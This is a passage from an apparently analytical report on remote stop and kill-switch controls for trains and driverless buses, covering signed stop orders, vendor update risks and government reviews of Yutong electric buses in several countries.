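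CISA knew of no attacks that used the weakness, and nobody can exploit it over the internet. Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credits, believes an attacker could shut down the entire national railway system. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reports that Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, considers a widespread attack hard because it would take special equipment, deep knowledge and many people near the tracks. Butera is probably right about a nationwide shutdown, but the Polish stops disrupted several regions without resources on that scale, and one freight train stuck on a busy line can delay many others.

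Smith found the problem in 2012 and later learned that someone had reported it in 2005 to the Association of American Railroads, which maintains the protocol. According to SecurityWeek, Smith wrote on X that the association had wanted proof from the real world, not just from a laboratory. Such proof is hard to provide safely because the test might stop a train or damage its brakes.

About 45,000 rear devices and 25,000 front devices need upgrading. The association has chosen a new radio standard, and upgrades are due to begin in 2026, according to GuruFocus' *Association of American Railroads Selects dot16 Protocol Pioneered by Ondas Networks* (2025), a press release from a company that stands to profit from the change. The association told Stephens (2025), in *Cybersecurity agency issues warning about end-of-train device vulnerability*, that it also hopes for better communication between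 the two ends of the train. That would also help with the problem at Granite Canyon.

Authentication can make a necessary stop fail. If the rear device only accepts orders with a valid digital key, a missing or outdated key could make it reject a real emergency order. Crews should therefore test the keys before departure, when a failure only delays the train.

### What vendor access and remote updates add

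An attacker must be within radio range to send a false stop order to a Polish train or an American freight train. Remote maintenance and over-the-air updates can remove that limit, and they also create a way to change the software that carries out stop orders. Athar and colleagues identify stolen vendor access, insecure updates and dependence on a single supplier as risks that grow with automation.

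The greatest danger is probably a fault that several safeguards share. If one update service supplies both the driving computer and the protection computer, a corrupted update could affect both, and keeping them separate would achieve little. Comparing the results of two protection computers doesn't help if both run the same faulty software, because both will produce the same wrong result. Signed updates don't solve this if the vendor signs the faulty software.

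A supplier can also stop trains without controlling their brakes. In 2022, trains run by the Danish state operator DSB stopped after a supplier shut down an application that drivers needed, although nobody had broken into DSB's own network. Ordinary maintenance can also stop trains. Moulson (2026) reports in *German railway says outage that halted all trains* that workers replacing a component on 23 June 2026 caused a communications failure that halted all trains in Germany for about two hours.

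Athar and colleagues also warn that a security patch may undermine the evidence behind a system's safety approval, while a slow new approval leaves a known weakness open. They recommend that railways authenticate and log every vendor session, limit what each session can access, and prepare to run trains under local control or with restricted movement when the automation is unreliable.

The paper reviews existing research and a small set of incidents, so it can't show how often these failures occur. It notes that attackers have rarely got into the core safety equipment in publicly known cases. For now, vendor access seems more likely to leave a train unable to move than to cause a collision. For example, researchers reported finding software locks that immobilized trains from the Polish maker Newag.

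### What buses can and cannot borrow

Many buses already have a fail-safe parking brake. Compressed air holds off its springs, so the brake comes on if the pressure drops too far. A driverless bus could also have a small protection computer, separate from the driving system, that can slow the bus but not speed it up.

Buses would also benefit from a modified form of permission to move. A control room could let a bus drive as far as the next safe stopping place and extend the permission as the bus advances. If the connection failed, the bus would continue to that place instead of stopping in a tunnel. Near a level crossing, it could follow a version of the ETCS conditional stop, halting before the rails if it has enough room and otherwise driving clear of them.

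A metro's wayside computer permits a train to proceed only after confirming that no other train is in the way, and fences or platform doors keep most people off the track. No control room can guarantee a bus a clear path, because a cyclist may turn into it a second later. The bus has to rely on its own sensors and on complex software that interprets what they detect. Engineers have no accepted way to show that such software would miss a pedestrian less than once in 100 million hours.

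A bus also lacks the protection of railway signalling, which normally keeps the next train far enough back to stop. A car may be following the bus at 10 m.

A train also stays on its rails while it brakes, even if all its computers have failed. A bus has to keep steering as it brakes, and cutting all its power at once could send it onto the pavement or into oncoming traffic. A remote stop therefore has to leave the steering, the brakes and enough of the sensors working until the bus is at rest.

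## Where should the stop control sit in a driverless bus?

The last-resort stop control in a driverless bus should probably sit in a small computer that is separate from the driving system and can slow the bus but not steer it or speed it up. The driving computer should still respond first to an ordinary stop order, because only it can find a safe place to stop and steer there. Bus makers publish little about where they put this control, so this recommendation is based mainly on engineering reasoning, research on cars and remotely driven vehicles, and the recall of a brake controller for heavy trucks.

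### The path of a stop order

Suppose a dispatcher sees on camera that a passenger has collapsed, and orders the bus to pull over. The order may cross six layers before the wheels slow down:

1. The operator's server checks the dispatcher's account and sends the order over the mobile network.
2. The telematics unit on the bus receives it.
3. A *gateway*, a computer that filters traffic between the outside connections and the internal networks, lets it through or blocks it.
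4. The automated driving computer picks a stopping place and plans a path to it.
5. The vehicle controller turns the plan into amounts of braking and motor power.
6. The brake controller sets the pressure at the wheels, the drive controller cuts the motor's pull, and the battery controller keeps current available until the bus is at rest.

A fault at any layer can lose, delay or change the order. An intruder at one layer can also send false orders to the layers below, unless those layers check what they receive. The gateway rarely blocks everything. It may stop ordinary messages from outside but let maintenance messages through, because technicians need them.

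Newer vehicles have fewer physical barriers between these layers. *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes an older design in which each control unit has a single function and a central gateway connects groups of these units. In the newer design, a powerful central computer coordinates a few *zonal controllers*, each of which handles the equipment in one part of the vehicle. This saves wiring and makes updates easier, but functions that used to run on separate units may now share a computer, separated only by software. The paper also describes intruders who enter through a minor component, such as the entertainment system, and work their way to a safety function. A stop control that is only another program on the central computer would be exposed to this kind of attack.

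### Four places for the control

| Position | If the layers above it are compromised | How gently it can stop the bus | How staff update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Only staff accounts are above it, and an intruder with one can send or block orders | As gently as the driving computer can | At any time, without touching the bus |
| Driving computer | It can reject forged orders and still find a safe place | Very gently, while steering | Often, usually over the air |
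| Separate safety controller | It can stop the bus even if the driving computer is corrupted, provided the brakes respond | Gently, but without choosing the place | Rarely, ideally by cable in the depot |
| Brake or power electronics | They can stop or disable the bus even if every other computer is corrupted | The brakes can act gently or hard, but a power cut leaves the bus rolling | With the component maker's firmware, followed by new tests |

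A stop control in the cloud is convenient for routine orders because the operator can change its rules for the whole fleet in an afternoon. But it can only send a request, which every layer on the bus has to carry out. One break-in could also expose the whole fleet. CISA describes a planning scenario in which someone brings malware into a control room on a USB stick and the vehicles stop working properly. The defence is to control physical access to the room and make each bus check the orders it receives.

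The driving computer stops the bus best, but it runs the most complicated software on board and receives the most frequent updates. Control room staff may want to stop a bus because this computer is malfunctioning, in which case sending it the stop order is not much use.

The brake controller is much better suited to stopping a moving bus than the power electronics, because it is close to the wheels and already brakes smoothly in normal operation. If the battery disconnected at 40 km/h and friction and air resistance slowed the bus by 0.1 m/s², the bus would roll for about 600 m and nearly two minutes on a level road, possibly without power steering. Cutting the power works well for immobilising a parked bus, so remote access to the battery controller creates an effective latent stop.

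### How a separate safety controller would work

The controller needs very few inputs: stop orders, wheel speed, a regular signal showing that the driving computer still works, and a switch on the bus for staff. Its outputs can be just as limited. It can stop the motor from driving the wheels, signal the brake controller to apply a set amount of braking and, if the bus doesn't slow down, release the air that holds off the parking brake. That last step is a rough way to stop, because the parking brake usually acts only on the rear wheels and without anti-lock control.

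Because the controller has no connection to the steering or the accelerator, even an intruder who takes it over completely can't use it to drive the bus into someone on purpose, which would be the worst kind of misuse. The intruder could still stop the bus in a bad place or stop many buses at once, which is the kind of misuse that a remote kill switch makes easiest.

Limiting the controller's functions also keeps its software small. Engineers can check a few thousand lines of code and test how the controller responds to every type of input, which they can't do for the driving software.

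The controller should have its own backup battery, so that a failure in the bus's main supply doesn't disable it. It could follow the fail-safe principle of train brakes and stop the bus when its own power runs low, but it shouldn't brake hard at a brief dip in power. A gentle stop from 40 km/h takes about 9 seconds, so even a small battery can run the controller until the bus stops. The steering and brakes also need backup power.

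The control room can send the stop order to both computers, which makes use of the driving computer's ability to find a safe place to stop without depending on it. The driving computer looks for a place while the safety controller counts down from, say, 30 seconds. When the countdown ends, the controller applies the brakes if the bus is still moving and otherwise holds it in place. For an urgent order, the countdown is zero.

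At 40 km/h, a bus whose driving computer ignores the order travels 333 m during a 30-second countdown. A 10-second countdown cuts this to 111 m, but a healthy bus may then have to stop in the traffic lane because it hasn't reached a bus stop.

The controller also needs more than one braking rate. If the steering sticks straight ahead as the bus enters a bend with a radius of 60 m at 40 km/h, hard braking at 5 m/s² stops the bus in 12 m, about 1.3 m off its path. Gentle braking at 1.2 m/s² takes 51 m and leaves the bus about 19 m off its path, where it may well have hit a building. The controller should therefore brake gently while the driving computer can still steer and hard when it can't, even though standing passengers may fall.

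### Objections to a separate controller

The most serious problem is that the safety controller can't choose where to stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre made without analysing the surroundings shouldn't be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) questions the assumption that less motion always means less risk. Both points apply to a controller that brakes after a countdown, wherever the bus is.

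Engineers could give the controller a map of tunnels and level crossings, but it would then need a reliable position and regular map updates, both of which could introduce errors or be attacked. *Automated vehicles* (2026) suggests not letting a vehicle drive where a minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable place. Applied strictly, this would rule out many useful bus routes, because few long routes have no tunnels, bridges or crossings. A more practical version is to let a bus enter a tunnel only when its computers are working properly and the road beyond the exit is clear.

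The controller is also one more component that can fail. If it brakes a bus by mistake once every 100,000 hours, a fleet of 200 buses that each run 16 hours a day, or 3,200 hours in total, would have about one such stop a month. That seems tolerable if the braking is gentle.

A controller that fails silently is harder to deal with, because nobody notices until they need it. Suppose this also happens once in 100,000 hours. If staff test the controller every morning, the chance that it is broken at a random moment is about 0.008%, compared with about 3% if they test it only once a year. In a simple daily test, the bus can roll a few metres in the depot while the control room sends a stop order and a computer records whether the wheels slow down.

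Finally, the controller may come from the same supplier as the driving computer, which creates the same risk of a shared fault as on trains. CISA describes a scenario in which an insider at a third-party supplier tampers with the circuit boards of automated vehicles. A second supplier, with its own signing keys and update service, would reduce this risk, but it would cost more and the two companies would have to agree on how their products interact. The operator should at least find out which software, chips and servers the two computers share.

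### A truck brake controller that was not isolated

The Bendix EC80, a brake controller for heavy trucks, shows what can happen when designers wrongly assume that two systems are separate. It runs the anti-lock brakes and related safety functions. It also receives a signal meant to control a warning lamp in the cab, carried over the electrical connection to the trailer, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E073*.

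In 2024, Bendix learned that electrical noise on this connection could make the controller process signals incorrectly or stop working. Bendix's *24E086 Chronology* lists 56 warranty cases that may be related. The company first recalled 442,139 units (NHTSA, 2024). It probably widened the recall later, because Justia's *BENDIX EC80 ECU 9999*, a copy of the regulator's data, lists 744,246 units and 30 part numbers instead of 16. A further recall included 337 replacement units from a production run that lasted until October 2025, a year after the first recall.

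The fault looked like a reliability problem until Ben Gardiner, a security researcher at the US freight trade association NMFTA, compared the old firmware with the corrected version. Gardiner reports in *Project Update EC80* that the update had also removed serious security flaws. Engineers had wrongly assumed that the brake controller was isolated from the trailer connection. In a moving truck, Gardiner's tests disabled the speedometer, dynamic steering and automatic gear changes. *CVE-2026-67560* (2026), an entry from the Spanish cyber security institute INCIBE, adds the anti-lock function to the possible losses.

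In August 2026, NMFTA (2026) concluded that six safety recalls also fixed security flaws, some of which an attacker could exploit wirelessly or through tracking equipment on a trailer. Gardiner praised Bendix's quick response, but thought fleets should have been told about the security flaws so that they could judge their own risk. The criticism is fair, because a fleet may postpone a fix for rare electrical noise but would want to quickly fix a weakness that someone can exploit deliberately.

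NMFTA's earlier analysis, *Bendix EC80 Recall Safety and Security Implications*, calls a complete loss of braking a very remote possibility, because heavy vehicles' anti-lock systems are designed to fail safe. If the system fails on a truck, the driver's pedal can normally still send air to the brakes. A driverless bus has nobody to press the pedal, so that fallback is less reassuring. All normal braking requests on a driverless bus are also automated, and Bendix found that one version of the controller could, in extremely rare situations, respond incorrectly to an automated request, for example from adaptive cruise control.

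The case doesn't show that city buses have the same fault. Bendix's data indicated that the problem affects only vehicles that tow others, although the title of Laskov (2026), *Hacking the brakes on school buses & heavy trucks*, mentions school buses. More generally, a drawing that shows two systems as separate doesn't establish that they are isolated. Somebody has to send faulty signals from one system in a laboratory and confirm that nothing changes in the other.

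NMFTA wants the next version of the trailer standard to leave the fault lamp as the only software function on this connection. A bus's safety controller should limit its inputs in the same way. If an input is only for reporting wheel speed, the controller should reject anything on it that isn't a plausible wheel speed.

### How the bus can recognise a genuine order

A controller that obeys every stop order would have the same weakness as the Polish radio-stop. To prevent this, the control room can digitally sign each order with a secret key. The bus checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't create signatures, so a thief who takes a bus apart can't extract a key that would stop the rest of the fleet.

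The safety controller should check the signature on a stop order itself. If the telematics unit checks it and then passes a plain "stop" to the internal network, anyone who takes over the telematics unit can forge that message. With the check in the safety controller, someone who takes over the layers in between can still block a stop order but can't forge one.

Similarly, the brake controller must be able to verify that a braking request came from the safety controller. An SAE method for this, J1939-91C, lets control units form a trusted network, renew their keys and exchange secured messages. *The Golden Tester* (2026) examined how much work it takes to build the method into vehicle hardware and software. Its tests used simulated control units, so they don't show how well the method would work on a bus in service.

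A signature doesn't prove that an order is new. Someone could record a genuine stop order on Monday and send it again on Friday with its signature intact, which engineers call a *replay*. The usual defence is to number the orders and have the bus reject any number that isn't higher than the last one it accepted. Each order should also name one bus, so that nobody can reuse it on another.

Numbering alone doesn't catch an order that somebody has held back. If somebody holds back order 57 and the control room sends nothing after it, the bus will still accept that order an hour later. Each order therefore also needs an expiry time, and the bus needs a clock that outsiders can't easily change. Alternatively, the bus can send a fresh random number that the control room must include in its reply, but the extra exchange of messages takes time in an emergency.

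The checks can be stricter for an order that lets the bus move again than for a stop order. It is usually better to obey a stop order that arrives five seconds late, but a late release order could start the bus while a technician is underneath. It makes sense to require the fresh random number for a release, where waiting a few seconds does no harm, and to accept a simpler check for a stop.

### Keeping the bus stopped, and getting it moving again

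After a remote stop, the safety controller should *latch*, meaning it holds the bus until it receives a separate release. Neither the end of the stop order nor a restart of the computer should release the bus. Otherwise, a brief power failure could set it moving.

The original text of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles, contains a weaker form of this rule. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the vehicle may leave its stopped state only once the system's own checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause has gone. Self-checks may be enough after a sensor fault, but they aren't enough after a remote order to stop, because the bus has no access to what the dispatcher saw and a corrupted driving computer may still pass its own checks.

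A latch can also trap the bus in a dangerous place. *Automated vehicles* notes that a stop on the hard shoulder may become unsafe as traffic changes, and that a remote operator may have to choose between leaving the vehicle there and moving it at considerable risk, both of which are unacceptable. Staff therefore need a way to move a latched bus slowly without fully releasing it.

The European regulation offers a useful model. Staff on board or in the control room may ask the driving system to move the stopped vehicle to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. Anyone driving it manually at that speed may use a remote control while walking beside it, within 10 m and in direct sight. The vehicle should normally keep detecting obstacles. At 6 km/h, a bus 8.3 m long needs about 11 seconds to clear a level crossing 10 m wide.

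This local override should require a physical key or a staff card, so that a passenger can't set it off by leaning on a switch. It should work only on the bus or right next to it, so that a distant intruder can't use it. It shouldn't depend on the mobile network, because staff are most likely to need it when the network has failed. The safety controller can enforce the speed limit by braking if the bus exceeds 6 km/h.

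Passengers need less control over the bus than staff do. The regulation gives them a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre and a way to get out once the vehicle has stopped. They don't need to be able to release the latch.

Afterwards, investigators need to find out who stopped the bus. The 2022 regulation requires the driving system to record each input from a remote operator, with the date, the position, the software version and a time accurate to one second. It also requires the stored data to be protected against manipulation. But the events it requires the system to record don't include orders that the bus rejected, and a rejected order might be the first sign of an attack. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest ones, so records of stop orders would be safer in a separate memory.

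One way to make a log *tamper-evident* is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its own content and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole recorder could recalculate every fingerprint, so the bus should regularly send its latest one to an outside party, such as the transit authority. The outside copy will reveal the change. This doesn't prevent tampering, and it can't show whether an entry was true when the bus wrote it.

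### What to do when the link drops

A bus that stops whenever it loses its link to the control room can make many false stops. If the bus brakes after 2 seconds without a signal, at 40 km/h it travels 22 m before braking begins and another 51 m under gentle braking. If each bus loses its link for more than 2 seconds once every 500 hours, 200 buses running 16 hours a day will make about 6 false stops a day (3,200 bus-hours ÷ 500), or more than 2,300 a year.

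The benefit is much smaller, at least in ordinary conditions. If outages last 30 seconds on average, each bus is out of contact for one sixty-thousandth of its time. If the fleet needs one remote stop a day, that stop would coincide with an outage about once in 160 years.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on emergencies and outages being unrelated. Sometimes they will be related, because a fire can destroy the antenna and an intruder who wants to keep a hijacked bus moving has a reason to block the link. So a bus shouldn't continue indefinitely without contact, but it doesn't have to brake within seconds.

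The best compromise is probably the rule adapted from metro signalling, with the next bus stop as the safe place to wait. Many outages will be over by the time the bus gets there, and it will often have been due to stop there anyway. If a whole district loses its network, buses will collect at bus stops, which is inconvenient but much better than stopping in junctions.

A second mobile network helps with ordinary outages. If both networks failed as often as in the example, but independently, a bus somewhere in the fleet would lose both links at once only about once in 13 years. But the networks may share masts and power supplies, and a tunnel can block both.

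The link between the driving computer and the safety controller needs a different rule. If the driving computer stops sending signals, nothing may be steering the bus, so the controller should brake almost at once. A timeout of 0.2 seconds adds only 2.2 m to the stopping distance at 40 km/h. A cable inside the bus is also far more reliable than a mobile network, so a short timeout causes few false stops.

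A vehicle that can't drive itself can't continue if it loses its link to the person driving it from the control room. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) finds that braking immediately to a standstill in this case has serious limits, partly because a vehicle that stops in its lane may be struck from behind. Germany's rules for remote driving require a system for minimal risk manoeuvres that is distinct from automatic emergency braking, but don't specify what it must be able to do. A bus that can drive itself has a better fallback, because its onboard system can take over from the remote driver.

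German law, in wording published by the Bundestag, the federal parliament, requires an automated vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk state, in effect to stop, if its radio link breaks or someone gains unauthorised access to it. The clause sets no time limit, so it seems to allow for a short gap in the connection and for driving on to a safe place. "Unauthorised access" needs careful interpretation, because if a bus stopped every time it detected a forged order, an attacker could stop it without a valid signature. The bus should reject and record such an order, and stop only if there are signs that somebody has actually gained access.

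### How the design fits the standards

The main standard for faults in vehicle electronics is ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises, and how easily somebody could prevent the harm. They combine these ratings into an *automotive safety integrity level* from A to D, with D the most demanding. A driverless bus will usually rate poorly on the last factor because it has no driver to correct a mistake.

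ISO 26262 treats false stops more seriously than the railway failure rates do, because engineers can class unwanted hard braking as a hazard in its own right. The safety controller then has the conflicting goals of braking when ordered and not braking hard without a valid reason.

At level D, the usual target for random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour for each safety goal. At that limit, the fleet of 200 buses, which runs about 1.17 million hours a year, would have one such failure roughly every 86 years on average. The lost-link rule in the example causes more than 2,300 false stops a year even when the hardware works perfectly. An operator who wants fewer unwanted stops should therefore review the timeout before buying better chips.

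ISO 26262 also lets engineers divide a demanding safety requirement between two components, each developed to a lower level, if they can show that the two are sufficiently independent. This supports using a separate safety controller, but engineers then have to consider whether shared suppliers undermine that independence. The standard mainly deals with faults, not attacks, so a bus also needs the cyber security analysis covered by a companion standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

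The European regulation only partly fits the two-computer design. It permits the remote operator to request a minimal risk manoeuvre from the driving system, but not to brake the vehicle directly. A manufacturer might solve this by presenting the safety controller as part of the driving system, which the regulation defines broadly as hardware and software.

Its braking limits also allow stops that could throw passengers off balance. A minimal risk manoeuvre should aim for no more than 4 m/s², with harder braking allowed after a severe failure. For normal driving with standing or unrestrained passengers, the limit is 2.4 m/s², and acceleration may change at up to 5 m/s³. Braking could therefore reach 2.4 m/s² in about half a second, but people need roughly a second to take a steadying step. The safety controller's normal setting should therefore be gentler than these limits.

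In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first worldwide regulations for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The version for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals covers buses, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Those countries have six months from the end of July to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, according to United Nations (2026) notices.

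This regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management and documented safety argument than on fixed tests, so a vendor will have to justify where it puts the stop control, and two vendors may justify different answers. The terms are also unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* summarises a proposal noting that the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination". Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean help with tactical decisions while the system continues to do all the driving. For now, a buyer who asks for a "remote stop" should specify which computer receives the order, how hard the bus brakes, and what happens if the driving computer doesn't respond.

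## Can manufacturers already disable buses and trains in service?

Some manufacturers can probably disable buses already in service, although nobody has publicly demonstrated it. The best evidence is a test in Norway that found a mobile connection to one bus model's battery and power controls. The evidence on trains comes from Poland, where researchers reported finding code that had kept trains from starting. That code acted on conditions stored on board, without needing an outside command. All of these buses and trains have drivers.

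### Two buses inside a mountain

In 2025, the Oslo transit authority Ruter tested a new Yutong bus from China and a three-year-old VDL bus from the Netherlands in a facility inside a mountain. The site blocks all radio communication, so engineers could examine the buses without outside interference, according to ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*. Ruter wanted to know whether the cameras could send pictures to anyone outside and whether a supplier could use its digital access to interfere with the bus.

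Ruter reported in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that the cameras had no internet connection. The supplier's access was more worrying, because Yutong can send over-the-air updates to each bus, and a mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card gives access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates, so Ruter found it much less interesting.

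Ruter found a route from the mobile network to the power controls, but did not report using it to stop the bus. The route would work as a kill switch only if Yutong could use it to change the battery controller's software or settings, and the controller accepted a change that cut off the current. Many electric vehicles avoid disconnecting the battery while the motor is drawing power, because doing so can damage the switches. If the Yutong bus does the same, its maker might be able to immobilise it at the depot but not stop it on the road.

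Ruter found no misuse. It later stressed that the risk was theoretical and that it had recorded no safety-related cases, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway*.

Reports often left out these qualifications. The Associated Press headline *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) omits "in theory". *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, says Ruter concluded that the buses posed a national security risk. Ruter asked the national authorities for help with further measures, but its technical finding was narrower.

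Testing one bus is enough to show that such a connection exists, and other buses of the same model probably have it too, because they usually share the same electronics. One test is less useful for counting how many buses are affected, because a Yutong built two years earlier, or for another country, may have a different telematics unit or settings.

The test also can't show whether Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because the Yutong was new and the VDL was three years old. The difference may have more to do with age than with country, so a new European bus would have been a better comparison. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* points out that other modern buses, such as the new Mercedes eIntouro, also receive over-the-air updates.

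Others besides the maker may also be able to use the connection. Experts found weaknesses in a Chinese software update platform whose customers include Yutong, and the provider fixed them after receiving the report. Ruter did not say whether an intruder could have reached a bus this way. An update platform that serves several makers is an attractive target for a *supply-chain attack*, in which someone compromises a product through its maker, a supplier or the update service.

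The Yutong bus is easy to protect in one respect. Its systems are only loosely integrated, and its critical functions connect to the outside world through a single link, so Ruter could isolate the bus or hold back updates to inspect them. The experts compared the functions of current buses to those of a 2016 car. They expect the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance and automation, unless owners take precautions first.

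A driverless bus would therefore probably be harder to isolate than the bus tested in the mountain. It would also need cameras that send video to its control room, so Ruter's reassuring result about the cameras wouldn't apply.

### What Yutong denies

Yutong told the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung that remote control of its buses was "technically impossible". According to electrive, the company said the telematics unit has no physical link to the steering, propulsion or braking. It also said over-the-air updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort functions, user interfaces and diagnostic software.

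Yutong's statement about steering and braking doesn't contradict Ruter, whose claim was about the battery and power supply. The two companies may disagree about the power supply, depending on what Yutong means by "propulsion". If it means only the motor and its controller, both could be right, because the telematics unit could reach the controller of the battery that powers the motor without having a link to the motor itself. If Yutong means the whole electric drive, including the battery, one of them is wrong.

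"No physical link" could mean only that two control units don't share a cable. They could still exchange messages through a gateway between them. To rule this out, Yutong would have to show that no other unit provides a route from one to the other.

Ruter and Yutong disagree more directly about what the updates can change. Ruter found that the supplier has access to control systems for both updates and diagnostics, while Yutong says its updates don't affect vehicle control systems. Both could be right if the connection to the battery only reads data, such as its temperature and charge. Reading data can't stop a bus, so the main point in dispute is whether anyone outside the bus can change the battery controller's software or settings.

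Yutong could test this by trying to send a harmless change to the battery controller of a parked bus while independent engineers watched. If the change arrived, it would confirm Ruter's claim. A failed attempt would be less conclusive because Yutong might not have tried hard enough, so the engineers would then have to read the controller's software to see what it accepts.

The operator's approval is a good safeguard only if the bus itself enforces it. If an operator approves updates by clicking a button on Yutong's server, Yutong or an intruder on that server may be able to skip this step. They can't skip it if the bus requires the operator's digital signature before installing an update.

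Yutong confirmed that operators can heat or cool the cabin remotely before the bus goes into service, but said that it has no access to this function itself. So at least one kind of remote command can reach equipment that uses the bus's electrical supply. "Remote control" is therefore too vague a term for this argument, although the heating and cooling function doesn't show that a remote command can disconnect the battery.

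The company also said that it stores its EU vehicle data, encrypted, in Frankfurt. That is relevant to surveillance, but where the data is stored has little to do with who can send software to a bus.

Yutong would probably lose most of its export business if it stopped a customer's buses, so deliberate misuse by the company is unlikely in ordinary times. That commercial incentive offers less protection against an intruder, or against a government that orders the company to act during a conflict.

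### Britain: a rule about updates

Other governments looked at their own buses, but none of the reviews in Britain, Denmark and Singapore has produced a published test like Ruter's.

In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords said that about 700 Yutong electric buses were running in Britain and asked for new security guidance for buyers. The minister replied that the government was looking into the reports from Norway, according to Westminster Brief's *Buses safety security*. British press reports that month said it was technically possible to disable the buses remotely. According to Kelsall (2026), in *British security services warn hundreds of EV buses*, British intelligence warned only that the buses might have the same "kill switch" as those in Norway. Without a test of a British bus, this warning adds little to Ruter's finding.

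The government took several months to reply in detail. On 11 March, the junior transport minister Simon Lightwood acknowledged that growing connectivity had implications for the cyber security of electric buses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Buses* (2026). Two weeks later, he declined to disclose anything until the government had updated Parliament's Transport Committee, Parallel Parliament also records.

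Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, wrote to the committee on 22 May, and it published her letter on 3 June. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises and quotes it. Alexander put the number of Yutong buses in England at just over 600, about 2% of all buses there but 12% of the 5,000 electric ones. She considered the risk under control because officials had judged the update procedures consistent with the government's security expectations. She wrote that the procedure "requires that such updates are not undertaken remotely" and that staff install them in a workshop or garage.

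This describes how people are supposed to install updates. A bus may still be able to receive an update by radio even if everyone follows the rule and uses a cable, so Alexander and the press accounts could both be right. To rule out a latent stop, the government would need evidence that the bus would refuse a wireless update, or that its telematics unit can't reach the battery controller.

Alexander relied on discussions and on assessments by the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle types for sale in Britain and is well placed to check a maker's documents and procedures. The Confederation of Passenger Transport, which represents bus and coach operators, also advised that passengers had no reason to worry, but it is less independent because its members own the buses. Neither body is known to have taken a Yutong bus apart, as Ruter did.

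### Denmark: a review of risk assessments

Movia, the transit authority for Zealand and the nearby islands, depends on Yutong far more than England does. As of November 2025, Yutong had made 262 (43%) of the 613 electric buses Movia needed for a normal weekday timetable, according to the City of Copenhagen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025). Movia expected Chinese manufacturers' combined share to reach 80% in summer 2027.

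Press reports, including Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses*, give a figure of 469 Chinese-made buses, while Movia counts 420 from Chinese makers. The difference of 49 matches the number of buses from Ebusco, a Dutch company that has its buses assembled in China. So an owner can't always tell who controls a bus's software from where the bus was built.

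In August 2025, before Ruter published its results, Movia asked the Danish civil protection agency whether the Chinese authorities could deactivate buses in Denmark. The agency replied that it knew of no case in which anyone had remotely deactivated an electric bus. That answer is only mildly reassuring, because a dormant stop function may leave no trace until someone uses it.

More usefully, the agency also told Movia to consider whether a compromised component shared by many buses could allow an attack on part or all of the fleet. It added that any component can have weaknesses, whoever makes it. For Chinese suppliers, it suggested looking at who owns the company, how easily someone could manipulate the product, and laws such as China's 2017 intelligence law.

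After Ruter's announcement, Movia accepted that a manufacturer could in principle deactivate a bus remotely, and began reviewing its own and its operators' risk assessments. It also concluded that nobody could drive the Yutong bus remotely, since its cameras were offline. That is reasonable, because a remote driver needs to see the road, but stopping the bus remotely doesn't require a view of the road.

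Reviewing operators' risk assessments can show whether they know which companies have remote access, who approves updates, and what security the contracts require. This matters in Denmark because the operators, not Movia, choose and maintain the buses. But an operator may know only what the manufacturer has told it, so its risk assessment can't independently confirm that a bus has no hidden stop function.

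### Singapore: assurances, then tests in private

Singapore's Land Transport Authority said the country's 20 Yutong electric buses have no remote command functions, according to Batam News Asia's *Transport safety in Singapore LTA tightens cybersecurity checks on public electric buses* (2026).

Jeffrey Siow, Singapore's acting transport minister, explained the basis for this on 12 January 2026. *Maintenance, Performance Optimisation and Control Deactivations of Electric Public Bus Fleets* (Ministry of Transport, 2026) records that the authority had carried out technical reviews with the bus makers, who assured it that they had no remote command capabilities. The authority would also conduct independent technical assessments to verify this.

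Two days later, Siow said in the Singapore Ministry of Transport's *Independent Testing to Verify Cybersecurity Capabilities of Electric Public Bus Manufacturer* (2026) that these assessments were under way, but that the government does not publish details of such findings because of the security implications. No results are publicly known. There is good reason to keep the details of a weakness secret until it is fixed, but the government could say whether the makers' assurances had held up without explaining how to attack a bus.

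The absence of a remote shutdown command is also only a limited assurance. A maker that can replace the firmware in the battery controller can disable the bus without one. The authority should also ask whether the bus can receive new software or settings wirelessly.

Singapore has a second safeguard that makes this less urgent. Authorised staff install all updates by cable at the depot, and only after the authority has checked and approved each update's purpose. This is stricter than the British procedure as Alexander described it, because a public body approves each change. The authority is studying how to move safely to over-the-air updates, since buses need security fixes promptly.

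Installing updates by cable stops a distant sender from updating the whole fleet at once, but it doesn't reveal what an update contains. An update that improves the heating could also contain code that disables the bus later, and somebody would have to examine the software itself to find that code.

### The Polish trains that would not start

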